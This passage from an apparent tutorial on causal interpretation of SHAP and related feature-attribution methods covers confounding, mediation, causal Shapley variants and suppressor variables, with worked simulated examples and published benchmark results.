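The errors for discounts and bug reports come from product need, which the company doesn't measure. The linear case shows how a missing confounder distorts a coefficient. Suppose the outcome is $Y = \beta X + \gamma U$ plus noise, and the data lack $U$. A regression of $Y$ on $X$ alone then gives, with enough data,

$$\beta + \gamma\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the average difference in $U$ that goes with one more unit of $X$. In the house example, suppose an extra square metre really adds 1 thousand to the price, a point on a scale of school quality adds 10 thousand, and each extra square metre goes with 0.1 points of school quality. The regression gives 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, which is the coefficient in the house model.

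The same calculation explains why the sign flips for discounts. By the simulation's formulas, customers whose discount is ten points larger have a product need about 0.65 standard deviations lower, which lowers their log-odds of renewal by about 0.8. The discount itself adds only 0.035. Including monthly usage and bug reports in the model reduces the bias because they carry some information about need, but most of that information is still missing.

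SHAP describes the model correctly here, because the model does lower its prediction for customers with larger discounts. A better model trained on the same eight columns would do so too, even with data from more customers, since a large discount is evidence of low need.

Randomisation would help. If the company gave out discounts by lottery, who received one would no longer depend on need. Where a full experiment is impossible, Dillon and colleagues suggest looking for partial randomness. The company might email a random group of customers to nudge them towards an offer, introduce the offer at different times in different places, or compare customers just above and just below a spending threshold for it.

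### Redundancy and double machine learning

Advertising spend also has two confounders, monthly usage and time since the last upgrade, but the company measures both. Once a model has these two features, advertising spend adds no information about renewal, so an ideal model would ignore it. XGBoost uses it anyway, because the program penalises complexity and using one column that summarises two others makes the model simpler. A feature can therefore have a large contribution even if the model could do without it. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, also conclude that, for Shapley values in general, removing a feature with a high value need not make predictions worse, and removing one with a low value can make them worse.

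Because the company has measured the confounders, it can correct this error with the data it already has. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, or double ML, which works in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spend from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and regress what is left of renewal on what is left of advertising spend.

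If advertising causes renewals, customers who got more advertising than predicted from their usage and upgrade date should also renew more often than predicted. The slope in the third step estimates the average effect of one more unit of advertising. In the simulation, double ML correctly showed no evidence of an effect (P = 0.85).

That result is less impressive than it looks, because advertising spend varies by at most about 5% either way among customers with the same usage and upgrade date. With so little variation, the third step could easily miss a real effect. We know it didn't miss one here only because the simulation gives advertising a weight of zero.

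For discounts, double ML wrongly estimated a large negative effect even after Dillon and colleagues controlled for all seven other features, because none of them fully substitutes for product need. The method works for advertising on the same data, but its output doesn't show whether it has worked or failed. An analyst has to judge from knowledge of the business whether a confounder is missing.

### Mediation

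A contribution can also miss an effect when there is no confounding at all. Suppose

$$M = 3X + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = 2M + \text{noise}$$

where the two noise terms are independent of each other and of $X$. $M$ is a mediator, a variable through which $X$ affects $Y$. Raising $X$ by one raises $M$ by 3 on average and therefore $Y$ by 6. But once a model has $M$, knowing $X$ doesn't improve its prediction of $Y$, so a regression on both gives $2M + 0 \cdot X$. Every interventional Shapley value for $X$ is then zero. The zero correctly describes the direct effect of $X$ with $M$ held fixed, and it is wrong as a description of the total effect.

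Sales calls in the simulation are a milder case. Each call directly adds 0.035 to the log-odds of renewal. It also counts as one more interaction with the customer, which adds 0.105, and it slightly increases product need, which adds about 0.126. The total is roughly 0.27. The XGBoost model used both sales calls and interactions and assigned much of the effect to interactions, so the contributions of sales calls understated their total effect. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came closer to the true effect. This worked because the simulation draws the number of sales calls at random. With real data, a model with only one feature would usually be badly confounded.

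Redundancy and mediation require opposite remedies. The analyst has to control for monthly usage when estimating the effect of advertising, because usage is a common cause, but has to leave out interactions when estimating the effect of sales calls, because interactions are a consequence of the calls. Both pairs appear in the data as two columns with overlapping information, so the analyst needs a causal graph to tell them apart.

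Dillon and colleagues consider it safer to control for a variable when in doubt, because wrongly controlling for one tends to hide real effects, while wrongly omitting one tends to create false ones. The exception is a collider, a variable that two others both influence, because controlling for it can create a false association.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists met this problem before SHAP. Medical papers often list all the coefficients of a regression in their second table, and readers take each one as the effect of its variable. Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named this the "Table 2 fallacy" in 2013. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that this is an error because every variable in a regression gets the same set of controls, although one variable may be a confounder for a second and a mediator for a third.

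Even the two coefficients in the house model have different causal meanings. Suppose builders used to build smaller houses, so that each extra year of age means one square metre less. Age then affects both area and price, so it is a confounder for the effect of area, and the regression correctly controls for it. If there are no other confounders, the coefficient of 2 is the total effect of a square metre on price. But area is a mediator for the effect of age. The coefficient of −3 compares houses of the same size that differ in age by one year, so it leaves out the effect of older houses being smaller. The total effect of a year of age is −3 + 2 × (−1) = −5.

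If the data also lack the district, the −3 isn't reliable even as a direct effect. Better districts have larger houses and higher prices. Old houses are otherwise smaller, so an old house that is as large as a new one is more likely to be in a better district. With area held fixed, the coefficient for age therefore includes part of what buyers pay for a better district. Area is a collider here, since age and district both influence it. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns about this bias in the coefficients of confounders generally and advises against interpreting those coefficients.

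*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* says that the coefficients of control variables aren't worth reporting in a study of one exposure. *Reflection on modern methods*, which also considers machine learning, gives an example in which a suitable regression can estimate the total effect of starting chemotherapy on the risk of blood clots. Estimating the effect of another variable generally requires a different regression with different controls.

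A SHAP bar chart has the same defect, because it ranks all of a model's features as though their contributions were comparable effects. In the chain from $X$ to $M$ to $Y$, the chart would show a long bar for $M$ and none for $X$. An analyst who wants to estimate several effects has to choose the controls separately for each one.

### When a causal reading holds

The economy's effect came out correctly in the simulation because the state of the economy is independent of everything else that affects renewal, including factors the company doesn't measure. Such independence is rare in ordinary data, but an experiment can produce some of it by assigning a feature at random.

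Randomising a feature removes confounding but leaves its mediators in place. If an experimenter assigned $X$ at random in the chain above, a model with both $X$ and $M$ would still give $X$ a weight of zero. To get the total effect of a randomised feature, the analyst also has to leave its consequences out of the model.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give conditions that can hold without an experiment. They start from the partial dependence plot, which shows the average output when the analyst sets one feature to the value $x$ in every record and leaves the other features $X_C$ alone:

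$$PD(x) = E\big[f(x, X_C)\big]$$

Pearl's back-door adjustment, a formula for estimating the effect of an intervention from observational data, has the same form:

$$E[Y \mid do(X_j = x)] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid X_j = x, X_C]\,\big]$$

The outer average on the right runs over the usual distribution of $X_C$. The plot therefore shows the causal effect if the model $f$ accurately predicts the average outcome for each combination of features and $X_C$ satisfies the back-door criterion. The criterion requires that no feature in $X_C$ is a consequence of $X_j$, and that $X_C$ blocks every path in the causal graph that connects $X_j$ to $Y$ and starts with an arrow into $X_j$. The analyst can use the data to check whether the predictions are accurate, but has to defend the causal graph on other grounds.

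Suppose area meets both conditions in the house model, with age as its only confounder. The partial dependence at 100 square metres is 240, which is also the value of the interventional value function when only area is present. The contribution of 40 then has a causal meaning: if every house had 100 square metres and nothing else changed except as a result, the average price would be 240 thousand instead of 200 thousand. If the effect is the same for every house, an owner can also infer that ten more square metres add 20 thousand. If age influences area, age fails the criterion, so its contribution of +30 has no such causal meaning even though it comes from the same model.

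Zhao and Hastie's result is about partial dependence, not Shapley values in general. In an additive model, a feature's Shapley value is its partial dependence minus the average output, but this can fail when features interact. In the earlier example of the product $x_1 x_2$, $x_1$ has a Shapley value of +3 at the input (−2, −3), but its partial dependence is flat because $x_2$ averages zero. Even if the product were the true law for the outcome, the +3 would not be the average effect of setting $x_1$ to −2.

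*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that when a model's inputs include a feature's consequences, the feature's partial dependence plot shows its natural direct effect on the model's output, which is the change when the other features keep the values they had before the intervention. The paper adds a second plot in which the consequences change with the feature. For $X$ in the chain, the partial dependence plot is flat and the second plot has a slope of 6. Drawing the second plot requires a model of how the features affect one another, and *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that such a model can be hard to establish in practice.

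### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Several methods take causal knowledge as an input and use it to compute the contributions. The chain makes them easy to compare. Suppose $X$ and $M$ average zero and the explained input has $X = 1$ and $M = 4$, so that 3 of the 4 come from $X$ and 1 comes from noise. The model's output is $2M = 8$, and the interventional explanation is 8 = 0 + 0 + 8, where the terms are the intercept, the contribution of $X$ and the contribution of $M$.

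*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) averages only over the orders in which known causes come before their effects. The method fills in absent features conditionally, so the expected output rises from 0 to 6 when $X$ joins first, and $M$ then adds the remaining 2. It gives up the symmetry axiom but keeps completeness. A user who prefers immediate causes can reverse the orders, which gives $X$ nothing and $M$ the whole 8.

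A single known cause is enough to restrict the orders, so the user doesn't need a complete graph. Frye and colleagues tested the method on census records, using a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which include marital status, education and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, and accounted for about 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex predicts several of the later features, so the asymmetric values show a pattern that can't be seen in the ordinary ones. But nobody knows the true figure for these data, so the experiment can't show that the asymmetric values are more accurate.

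The causal interpretation also depends on more than the order. Because the method fills in absent features conditionally, it can't tell whether $X$ influences $M$ or whether both have a hidden common cause. *Causal Shapley Values* fixes this by changing the value function to

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

where the intervention applies to the real features, so that their consequences follow. If $X$ and $M$ are correlated only because of a common cause, setting $X$ doesn't change $M$, and $X$ gets zero. If $X$ influences $M$, the value function is 6 with $X$ set and 8 with $M$ set or with both. Averaging over the two orders gives $X$ 3 and $M$ 5.

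The user has to group the features, put the groups in causal order and, as *shapr* describes, state whether the features in each group share hidden causes. With this information, *Causal Shapley Values* can split each contribution into a direct part and an indirect part that acts through other features. In the chain, $X$'s contribution of 3 is entirely indirect.

Combining the causal value function with the restricted orders again gives 6 and 2. *Causal Shapley Values* points out a drawback of restricting the orders. Consider a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes". When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the user adds a causal arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, restricting the orders changes these contributions to 0 and 1/2, even though the data and the model are the same.

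Both methods explain the model's output, so they inherit any confounding in the model itself. In the retention simulation, the model lowers its prediction when the discount rises, and a correct causal graph of the features wouldn't change that. Do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, explain the real outcome instead:

$$v(S) = E\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

This matters most when the outcome causes the feature, as a disease causes a symptom. Changing the symptom changes a diagnostic model's output but not the disease, so only the do-Shapley value is zero. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also demonstrates this difference.

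Do-Shapley values have stronger requirements. According to *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), the user must know the causal graph, including the outcome, and the value of every set of features must be identifiable, which means that the graph and the observed data together determine it. Hidden confounders are acceptable if this still holds. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) shows that checking each variable separately is enough to establish identifiability, so 20 features require 20 checks instead of more than a million. In the retention data, the discount would fail its check because the company doesn't record need, which influences both discount and renewal. Do-Shapley values target the quantity the manager wants, but the data can't determine it for the discount.

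### Edge interventions and causal Integrated Gradients

Another disadvantage of restricting the orders is that when a cause and its effect interact in the model, the effect gets all the credit for the interaction, because the cause always joins first. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes DAG-SHAP, which assigns credit to the arrows of the graph instead of to the features. An edge intervention fixes the value that a feature passes along one arrow and leaves its other arrows alone. The method averages over the orders in which an arrow into a feature comes before the arrows out of it. A feature's contribution is the sum of the credit for its outgoing arrows. In the chain, $X$ gets 6 through its arrow to $M$, and $M$ gets 2.

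Sun and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a feature $X_1$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a second feature $X_2$ equal to $X_1$ plus another such draw, and an output equal to the larger of the two. For the input (1, 2), symmetric causal Shapley values give 3/4 to $X_1$ and 5/4 to $X_2$, while DAG-SHAP gives 3/2 and 1/2. The example exaggerates the reversal because it starts from an output of 0 but later fills in the second draw with its average of 1/2, and $X_1$ gets the credit for that half. Starting from the true average output of 1, the causal Shapley values are 1/4 and 3/4, and DAG-SHAP gives 1/2 to each, so it still moves credit towards the cause, $X_1$, but doesn't rank it first.

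DAG-SHAP also remains somewhat sensitive to arrows of zero strength, even though they have no effect on anything. In the model that outputs 1 if exactly one feature is "yes", adding such an arrow changes the contributions from 1/4 each to 1/6 and 1/3, a smaller change than with the restricted orders.

The user has to supply a complete graph of the features without cycles. In tests with neural networks, DAG-SHAP came closest to a benchmark on all three datasets:

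| Data | Average error of DAG-SHAP | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, four features | 6.84 | 19.80 (interventional) |
| Census income | 0.12 | 0.21 (causal Shapley) |
| Wages of young men | 0.08 | 0.27 (interventional) |

DAG-SHAP also had the smallest errors with XGBoost. However, Sun and colleagues built the benchmark themselves by splitting each feature into copies with one outgoing arrow each, which is close to the way DAG-SHAP works. The small errors therefore show that the method meets its own definition of a good attribution, and a different definition would produce a different ranking.

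All these Shapley methods become slow with many features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts a faster method, Integrated Gradients, which credits each feature for its own movement from the baseline. The causal version first trains a simple model to predict each feature from its causes. It then credits the causes for the part of the movement they explain and the feature itself for the rest. In the chain, with zero as the baseline, $M$ moves by 4. Of that movement, 3 comes from $X$ and adds 6 to the output, so $X$ gets 6 and $M$ gets 2. The basic version follows indirect effects over one arrow only, though an extension follows longer paths.

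The method requires a graph without cycles and a model whose gradients can be computed. Michiels and colleagues tested it on simulated data against the true effect of changing one feature on the model's output, including effects that pass through other features. For features that no other feature causes, its ranking matched the ranking by true effect almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values did almost as well but took hours instead of minutes. Ordinary Integrated Gradients and conditional Shapley values did much worse. Michiels and colleagues gave the causal methods the simulation's exact equations, so the results show how well these methods work with perfect causal knowledge.

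Further tests used gene activity, where some genes, called transcription factors, regulate others. In simulated cells with a known regulatory network, the causal version was best at finding the regulators that drove the simulation. In real blood cells treated with interferon, an immune signal, it ranked the regulators that respond to interferon higher than ordinary Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP did. The two older methods were better at finding the genes whose activity differed most between treated and untreated cells. These genes are often further down the causal chain, so the best method depends on which genes the biologist is looking for.

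Extra arrows in the graph did almost no harm in these tests, but missing or reversed arrows made the results worse. A hidden confounder biases the contributions because the method attributes the confounder's influence to the feature. Michiels and colleagues therefore regard a high-ranking gene as a candidate for an experiment.

| Method | What it explains | What the user must know | $X$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
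| Interventional Shapley | model's output | nothing about causes | 0 | 8 |
| Conditional Shapley | model's output | how the features are distributed together | 3 | 5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | model's output | a partial causal order | 6 | 2 |
| Causal Shapley, all orders | model's output | a partial causal order and which groups share hidden causes | 3 | 5 |
| Do-Shapley | real outcome | a causal graph from which every value is identifiable | 3 | 5 |
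| DAG-SHAP | model's output | the complete graph of the features | 6 | 2 |
| Causal Integrated Gradients | model's output | the complete graph of the features | 6 | 2 |

Each row adds up to 8, so no row can contain both total effects, which add up to 14. Setting $X$ to 1 instead of 0 raises the average outcome by 6, and setting $M$ to 4 instead of 0 raises it by 8. The part of $M$ that comes from $X$ counts in both effects. A complete explanation can count that part only once, so at least one of the two variables must get less than its total effect.

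Interactions between features cause a similar mismatch. Sun and colleagues describe a model of heart-attack risk in which the average effects of a higher body-mass index and less sleep add up to 9 percentage points, but one person's predicted risk rises by 11 points because the two factors reinforce each other. An attribution method might assign 6.5 of the 11 points to body-mass index and 4.5 to sleep. The person's doctor would learn more from the predicted risk with two more hours of sleep. If the model meets the conditions for a causal reading, the doctor could use that prediction to estimate what the extra sleep would do.

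## Features with weight but no link to the outcome

In the simulated subscription business, bug reports had no effect on renewals, but customers who reported more bugs did renew more often. A model can also give weight to a feature that isn't even associated with the outcome. Suppose the outcome is a signal $s$, and that one feature records the signal plus noise while another records only the noise:

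$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Let $s$ and $d$ be independent standard normal variables, with $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$. On its own, $x_2$ is useless for predicting $s$. The best prediction from $x_1$ alone is $x_1/2$, with an error variance of 1/2. But $x_1 - x_2$ equals $s$, so the best model gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, as large in absolute value as the weight of $x_1$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. For an input with $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, the interventional explanation is 1 = 0 + 3 − 2, with −2 for $x_2$. The conditional contribution of $x_2$ is −0.25, which is smaller in absolute value but still not zero.

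The house data could contain a suppressor too. Suppose that the area column includes the cellar, that buyers pay nothing for cellars, and that a second column gives the cellar's size, which is unrelated to the living area. An accurate model is then

$$\text{price} = 40 + 2 \cdot \text{total area} - 2 \cdot \text{cellar}$$

Suppose the average house has a total area of 100 square metres, 20 of them in the cellar. A house with a total area of 110 and a cellar of 30 then gets the explanation 200 = 200 + 20 − 20, where the terms on the right are the average price in thousands, the contribution of total area and the contribution of cellar area. The −20 cancels the +20 that the model added for extra floor area that buyers ignore. Houses with large cellars sell for as much as the others, but the owner may conclude from the −20 that the cellar lowers the price by 20 thousand.

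*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model has to use age to determine whether a reading is high, and age therefore gets weight. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses examples of this kind to dispute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret.

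### Activation patterns

Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models in 2014, in a paper on brain imaging. A model's weights describe how to extract the signal from the measurements. Haufe and colleagues instead wanted to know how the signal shows up in each measurement, and for that they used the covariance of each feature with the model's output, which they called the activation pattern. In the first example the output is $s$, so

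$$\text{Cov}(x_1, s) = \text{Var}(s) = 1, \qquad \text{Cov}(x_2, s) = \text{Cov}(d, s) = 0$$

The suppressor gets zero. In the house example, the cellar gets zero as well.

The zero depends on how well the model has learned. If the model were $x_1 - 0.5x_2$, its output would be $s + 0.5d$, and the pattern would give $x_2$ a value of +0.5, even though $x_2$ is unrelated to the outcome and has a negative weight. For an ordinary least-squares regression, each feature's covariance with the output equals its covariance with the outcome, so an analyst could calculate the whole pattern from the data without the model.

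### Breakfast and diabetes

Suppressors often arise when the outcome causes one of the features, as a disease causes an abnormal test result. *cc-Shapley*, by Jörg Martin and Stefan Haufe, describes a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified model,

$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \cdot \text{carbohydrate} + 40 \cdot \text{diabetes} + \text{noise}$$

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and breakfast has no connection with having diabetes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of diabetes given both measurements is approximately

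$$\sigma\big(0.4\,(\text{glucose} - 0.4 \cdot \text{carbohydrate} - 109)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that converts log-odds to probabilities. Carbohydrate enters with a minus sign.

Consider two patients with a glucose reading of 130, one after a large breakfast (85) and one after a small breakfast (35):

| What the doctor knows | Large breakfast | Small breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 15% | 15% |
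| carbohydrate | 15% | 15% |
| glucose | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| both | 0.5% | 93.5% |

Without diabetes, the first patient's expected reading is 85 + 34 = 119, so breakfast accounts for most of the 130. The second patient's expected reading is 99 without diabetes and 139 with it, so the 130 points to diabetes. Averaging over the two orders gives these conditional Shapley explanations, with glucose before carbohydrate and all numbers in percentage points:

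$$0.5 = 15 - 5.9 - 8.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 93.5 = 15 + 40.6 + 37.9$$

Carbohydrate contributes −8.6 after the large breakfast and +37.9 after the small one. A reader who saw this pattern across many patients might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

The association appears only once the glucose reading is known, because breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose, which makes it a collider. If a patient with a reading of 130 ate little, something other than breakfast must have raised it, and diabetes is the most likely cause. Carbohydrate's whole Shapley value comes from the order in which glucose is known first. When carbohydrate is known first, it adds nothing, because breakfast alone leaves the probability of diabetes at 15%.

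### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe remove it by treating the feature under study differently from the others, which they call its context. They observe the feature but set the context by intervention:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

The cc-Shapley value (cc for "causal context") averages these differences over all sets $S$ with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets the glucose reading to 130 by hand, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gives no information about diabetes and carbohydrate gets zero. Glucose keeps its values of −5.9 and +40.6, because breakfast still helps a doctor interpret the reading. Two causal variants from the previous section handle this case less well. Do-Shapley values give zero to glucose too, as they do to any symptom, and causal Shapley values still give carbohydrate a negative contribution after a large breakfast.

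However, the cc-Shapley values do not satisfy completeness. They add up to 9.1% and 55.6% for the two patients, while the actual probabilities are 0.5% and 93.5%. The values also describe the real outcome rather than the output of one trained model.

Collider bias can also reverse the sign of an informative feature's attribution. In a second simulation, a high body-mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both diabetes and body-mass index raise two blood-sugar measurements. Ordinary Shapley values make a high index look protective because the index partly explains high sugar readings. The cc-Shapley values have the expected sign.

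Martin and Haufe tested the method on real data, using measurements of eight proteins in cells and a published causal graph. They predicted the level of one of the proteins, PKA. Two others, PKC and P38, are connected to PKA through colliders. On its own, a high level of PKC is associated with slightly more PKA. The ordinary Shapley values for PKC were mixed or negative, while the cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive relation. Many high values of P38 also got negative ordinary Shapley values, and the cc-Shapley values were again closer to the association between P38 alone and PKA.

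The protein results are weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the correct attributions for the proteins. Agreement with the one-feature association is a plausible check, but the method exists because that association can be incomplete. Martin and Haufe also calculated the values on cases they generated from a causal model fitted to the measurements, so the results depend on that model as well as on the graph. The method assumes no hidden confounders and requires training two models for every combination of feature and context.

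### Which methods credit a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out by hand what common methods do with a suppressor. They use two classes, −1 and +1. The first feature is the class plus noise, the second is noise alone, and the two noises have correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. The best classifier is linear, with weights in the ratio

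$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor has nonzero weight whenever the noises are correlated. If $c = 0.8$ and the noise in the informative feature is three times as strong as the noise in the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude as the informative feature's. Keeping only the top-ranked features would therefore not exclude the suppressor.

| Method | What it measures | Credit for the suppressor |
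|---|---|---|
| Weights, gradients, LIME | the model's slope, or an approximation of it | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | slope times distance from the baseline | yes |
| Shapley values of the output, both versions | average change in the expected output | yes |
| Partial dependence | average output with the feature set to a value | yes |
| Permutation importance | loss of accuracy after shuffling the feature | yes |
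| Nearest counterfactual | smallest change of input that reaches the decision boundary | yes |
| Activation pattern | covariance with the output | no |
| M-plot | average output among cases with a given value of the feature | no |
| FIRM | how much the M-plot varies | no |

Wilming and colleagues give a formula for Integrated Gradients that contains squares of the inputs, which is wrong for a linear model. But the correct formula also gives the suppressor a nonzero attribution unless the suppressor equals its baseline value. They also analyse Shapley values of explained variance, which are zero for the suppressor if the analyst uses one model throughout, but not if they train a separate model for each set of features.

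The methods in the last three rows measure how one feature is associated with the output when the others vary naturally. The conditional Shapley value does this only for the feature that comes first in an ordering. It also measures what the suppressor adds once $x_1$ is known, which is when the suppressor is useful.

Researchers often judge explanation methods with a test similar to permutation importance, checking whether accuracy falls when they remove or shuffle the features a method ranks highest. Methods score better on this test when they credit suppressors, so it can't show whether suppressors should get credit.

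### PatternGAM

An additive model can have the same problem, because the shape function of a suppressor isn't flat. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend the activation pattern to these models with a method called PatternGAM (GAM stands for generalised additive model). The direct analogue is the covariance of each shape function with the model's output on the model's own scale, such as log-odds. Since shape functions differ in scale, these numbers are hard to compare. PatternGAM therefore fits a separate logistic regression that predicts the outcome from one shape function at a time, and replaces the original curve with

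$$f_i^{\text{new}}(x_i) = b_i f_i(x_i) + d_i$$

where $b_i$ and $d_i$ are the slope and intercept of that regression. For a suppressor whose curve is unrelated to the outcome, $b_i$ is zero and the new curve is flat.

The new curve can differ from the old one only in height and direction, so it can't show a relation of a different shape. The regression also ignores how tall the original curve was, so a feature that the model barely uses can end up with a prominent curve if its values correlate with the outcome.

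Clark and colleagues illustrate three kinds of discrepancy with a model that predicts deaths from the hospital records in the MIMIC-IV database:

- An indirect cause predicts death on its own, but the full model doesn't use it.
- A classical suppressor has weight in the model, but doesn't predict death on its own.
- A negative suppressor predicts death somewhat, but the model uses it in the opposite direction.

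A small change to the first example produces a negative suppressor, the most surprising of these. Let $x_2 = d + 0.2s$, so that $x_2$ is now positively correlated with the signal. The best predictor is $1.25x_1 - 1.25x_2$. The weight on $x_2$ is negative because $x_2$ is still more useful for removing noise than for indicating the signal.

A second case study uses COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. Clark and colleagues report that PatternGAM also separates information about the outcome from suppression effects here, while the usual curves mix the two. The correct attributions are unknown for both datasets, so they also tested the method on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which the informative pixels are known. They report significant improvements over popular attribution methods and over the usual reading of additive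 models. Their score penalises an explanation for crediting uninformative pixels but not for missing informative ones, which suits a method designed to remove false positives.

### PatternLocal

For other models, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, apply the pattern to a local surrogate. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

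1. Fit a linear surrogate with weights $w$ near the explained input, with LIME, KernelSHAP or gradients.
2. Calculate the surrogate's output $\tilde y = w^\top x$ for real training cases, giving more weight to cases near the explained input.
3. Calculate each feature's weighted covariance with $\tilde y$ and divide by the weighted variance of $\tilde y$ plus a penalty $\lambda$.

They use the surrogate's output in the third step because regressing on the true labels would explain the task instead of the model.

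Their small example builds three features from two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a noise term $d$: $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$. The class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign, and the model uses $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. The surrogate's slopes for the three features are $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_1 - s_2$, so the suppressor $x_3$ usually has a non-zero slope. But its covariance with the surrogate's output is zero, because it is proportional to $s_2 - s_1 + (s_1 - s_2) = 0$.

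This derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so the exact zero holds only for a very wide neighbourhood. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the weighting makes the features nearly uncorrelated and equally variable, and the pattern becomes proportional to the surrogate's weights again. The user therefore has to trade local accuracy against the removal of suppressors.

The main benchmark was again XAI-TRIS, with 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing shapes made of four blocks on a noisy background. Smoothing the noise correlates background pixels with those inside the shapes, which makes the background pixels suppressors. The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far an explanation's credit would have to move to match the informative pixels. PatternLocal did clearly better than the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and also when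 the shapes were moved and rotated in uncorrelated noise. With moved and rotated shapes in correlated noise, it beat the other explanation methods, but two edge-detection filters did as well or better. These filters don't use the model at all, so a good score on this benchmark doesn't show that an explanation describes the model. A further experiment supports the claim about suppressors more directly. As Gjølbye and colleagues replaced uncorrelated noise with correlated noise, every other method got worse, while PatternLocal stayed stable.

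They also inserted artificial lesions into brain scans and trained a network to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. The importance mass error (IME) is the share of the credit that falls outside the lesions. Lower is better for both scores:

| Method | EMD, all regions | EMD, top regions | IME, all regions | IME, top regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
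| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |

Over all regions, PatternLocal does only slightly better than LIME and worse than Integrated Gradients. It has the lowest EMD only among regions with an importance above 0.9, where 83% of its credit still lies outside the lesions. Integrated Gradients has a much lower IME among the top regions, though its IME varies greatly between scans. Gjølbye and colleagues reasonably argue that users look mainly at the top regions, but the ranking of methods depends on considering only those regions.

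Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods on images with known answers, which a user with real data doesn't have. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one and several competitors had none. The published version adds a test on brain recordings of imagined movements, and they describe the explanations there as physiologically plausible.

### Is the weight a false positive?

Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. They argue that people assume such an association when an explanation highlights a feature. By this definition, any importance attributed to a suppressor is a false positive. Clark and colleagues list the practical harms: scientists waste time on hypotheses about suppressors, managers change a feature without changing the outcome, and reviewers reject a sound model because it uses a feature that looks irrelevant.

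An auditor can reply that the model does use the feature. Janzing and colleagues take this position on interventional Shapley values, which are meant to show how the program responds to its inputs. In the signal example, suppose the sensor for $x_2$ fails and always reports 0. The output becomes $s + d$, with an error variance of 1, twice that of a model built without $x_2$. An engineer who removed $x_2$ from the explanation because its pattern is zero would miss this risk.

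The disagreement is sharper when the suppressor is a protected characteristic. Suppose an entrance test understates one group's ability by ten points, and ability doesn't differ between groups. The best prediction of ability adds ten points to that group's scores. Group membership is then a suppressor with a pattern of zero, yet two applicants from different groups with the same score get predictions ten points apart. A regulator who forbids any use of group membership needs to see those ten points. But they correct for the test's error and don't imply that the group is more able, so deleting the column would make the predictions unfair to the group.

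Both sides are right about different questions. For $x_2$ in the signal example, the answers are:

| Question | Answer | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if someone overwrites $x_2$ alone? | yes, by −1 per unit | run the model on changed inputs |
| Does $x_2$ improve the predictions? | yes, the error variance falls from 1/2 to 0 | train models with and without it |
| Does $x_2$ alone indicate the outcome? | no | compare it with the outcome in the data |
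| Would changing the noise itself change the outcome? | no | use causal knowledge |

The credit for $x_2$ is correct for the first question but a false positive for the third or fourth. Readers could recognise a suppressor from an explanation that shows both the weight and the pattern, because only the weight would be large.

### The limit of looking at one feature at a time

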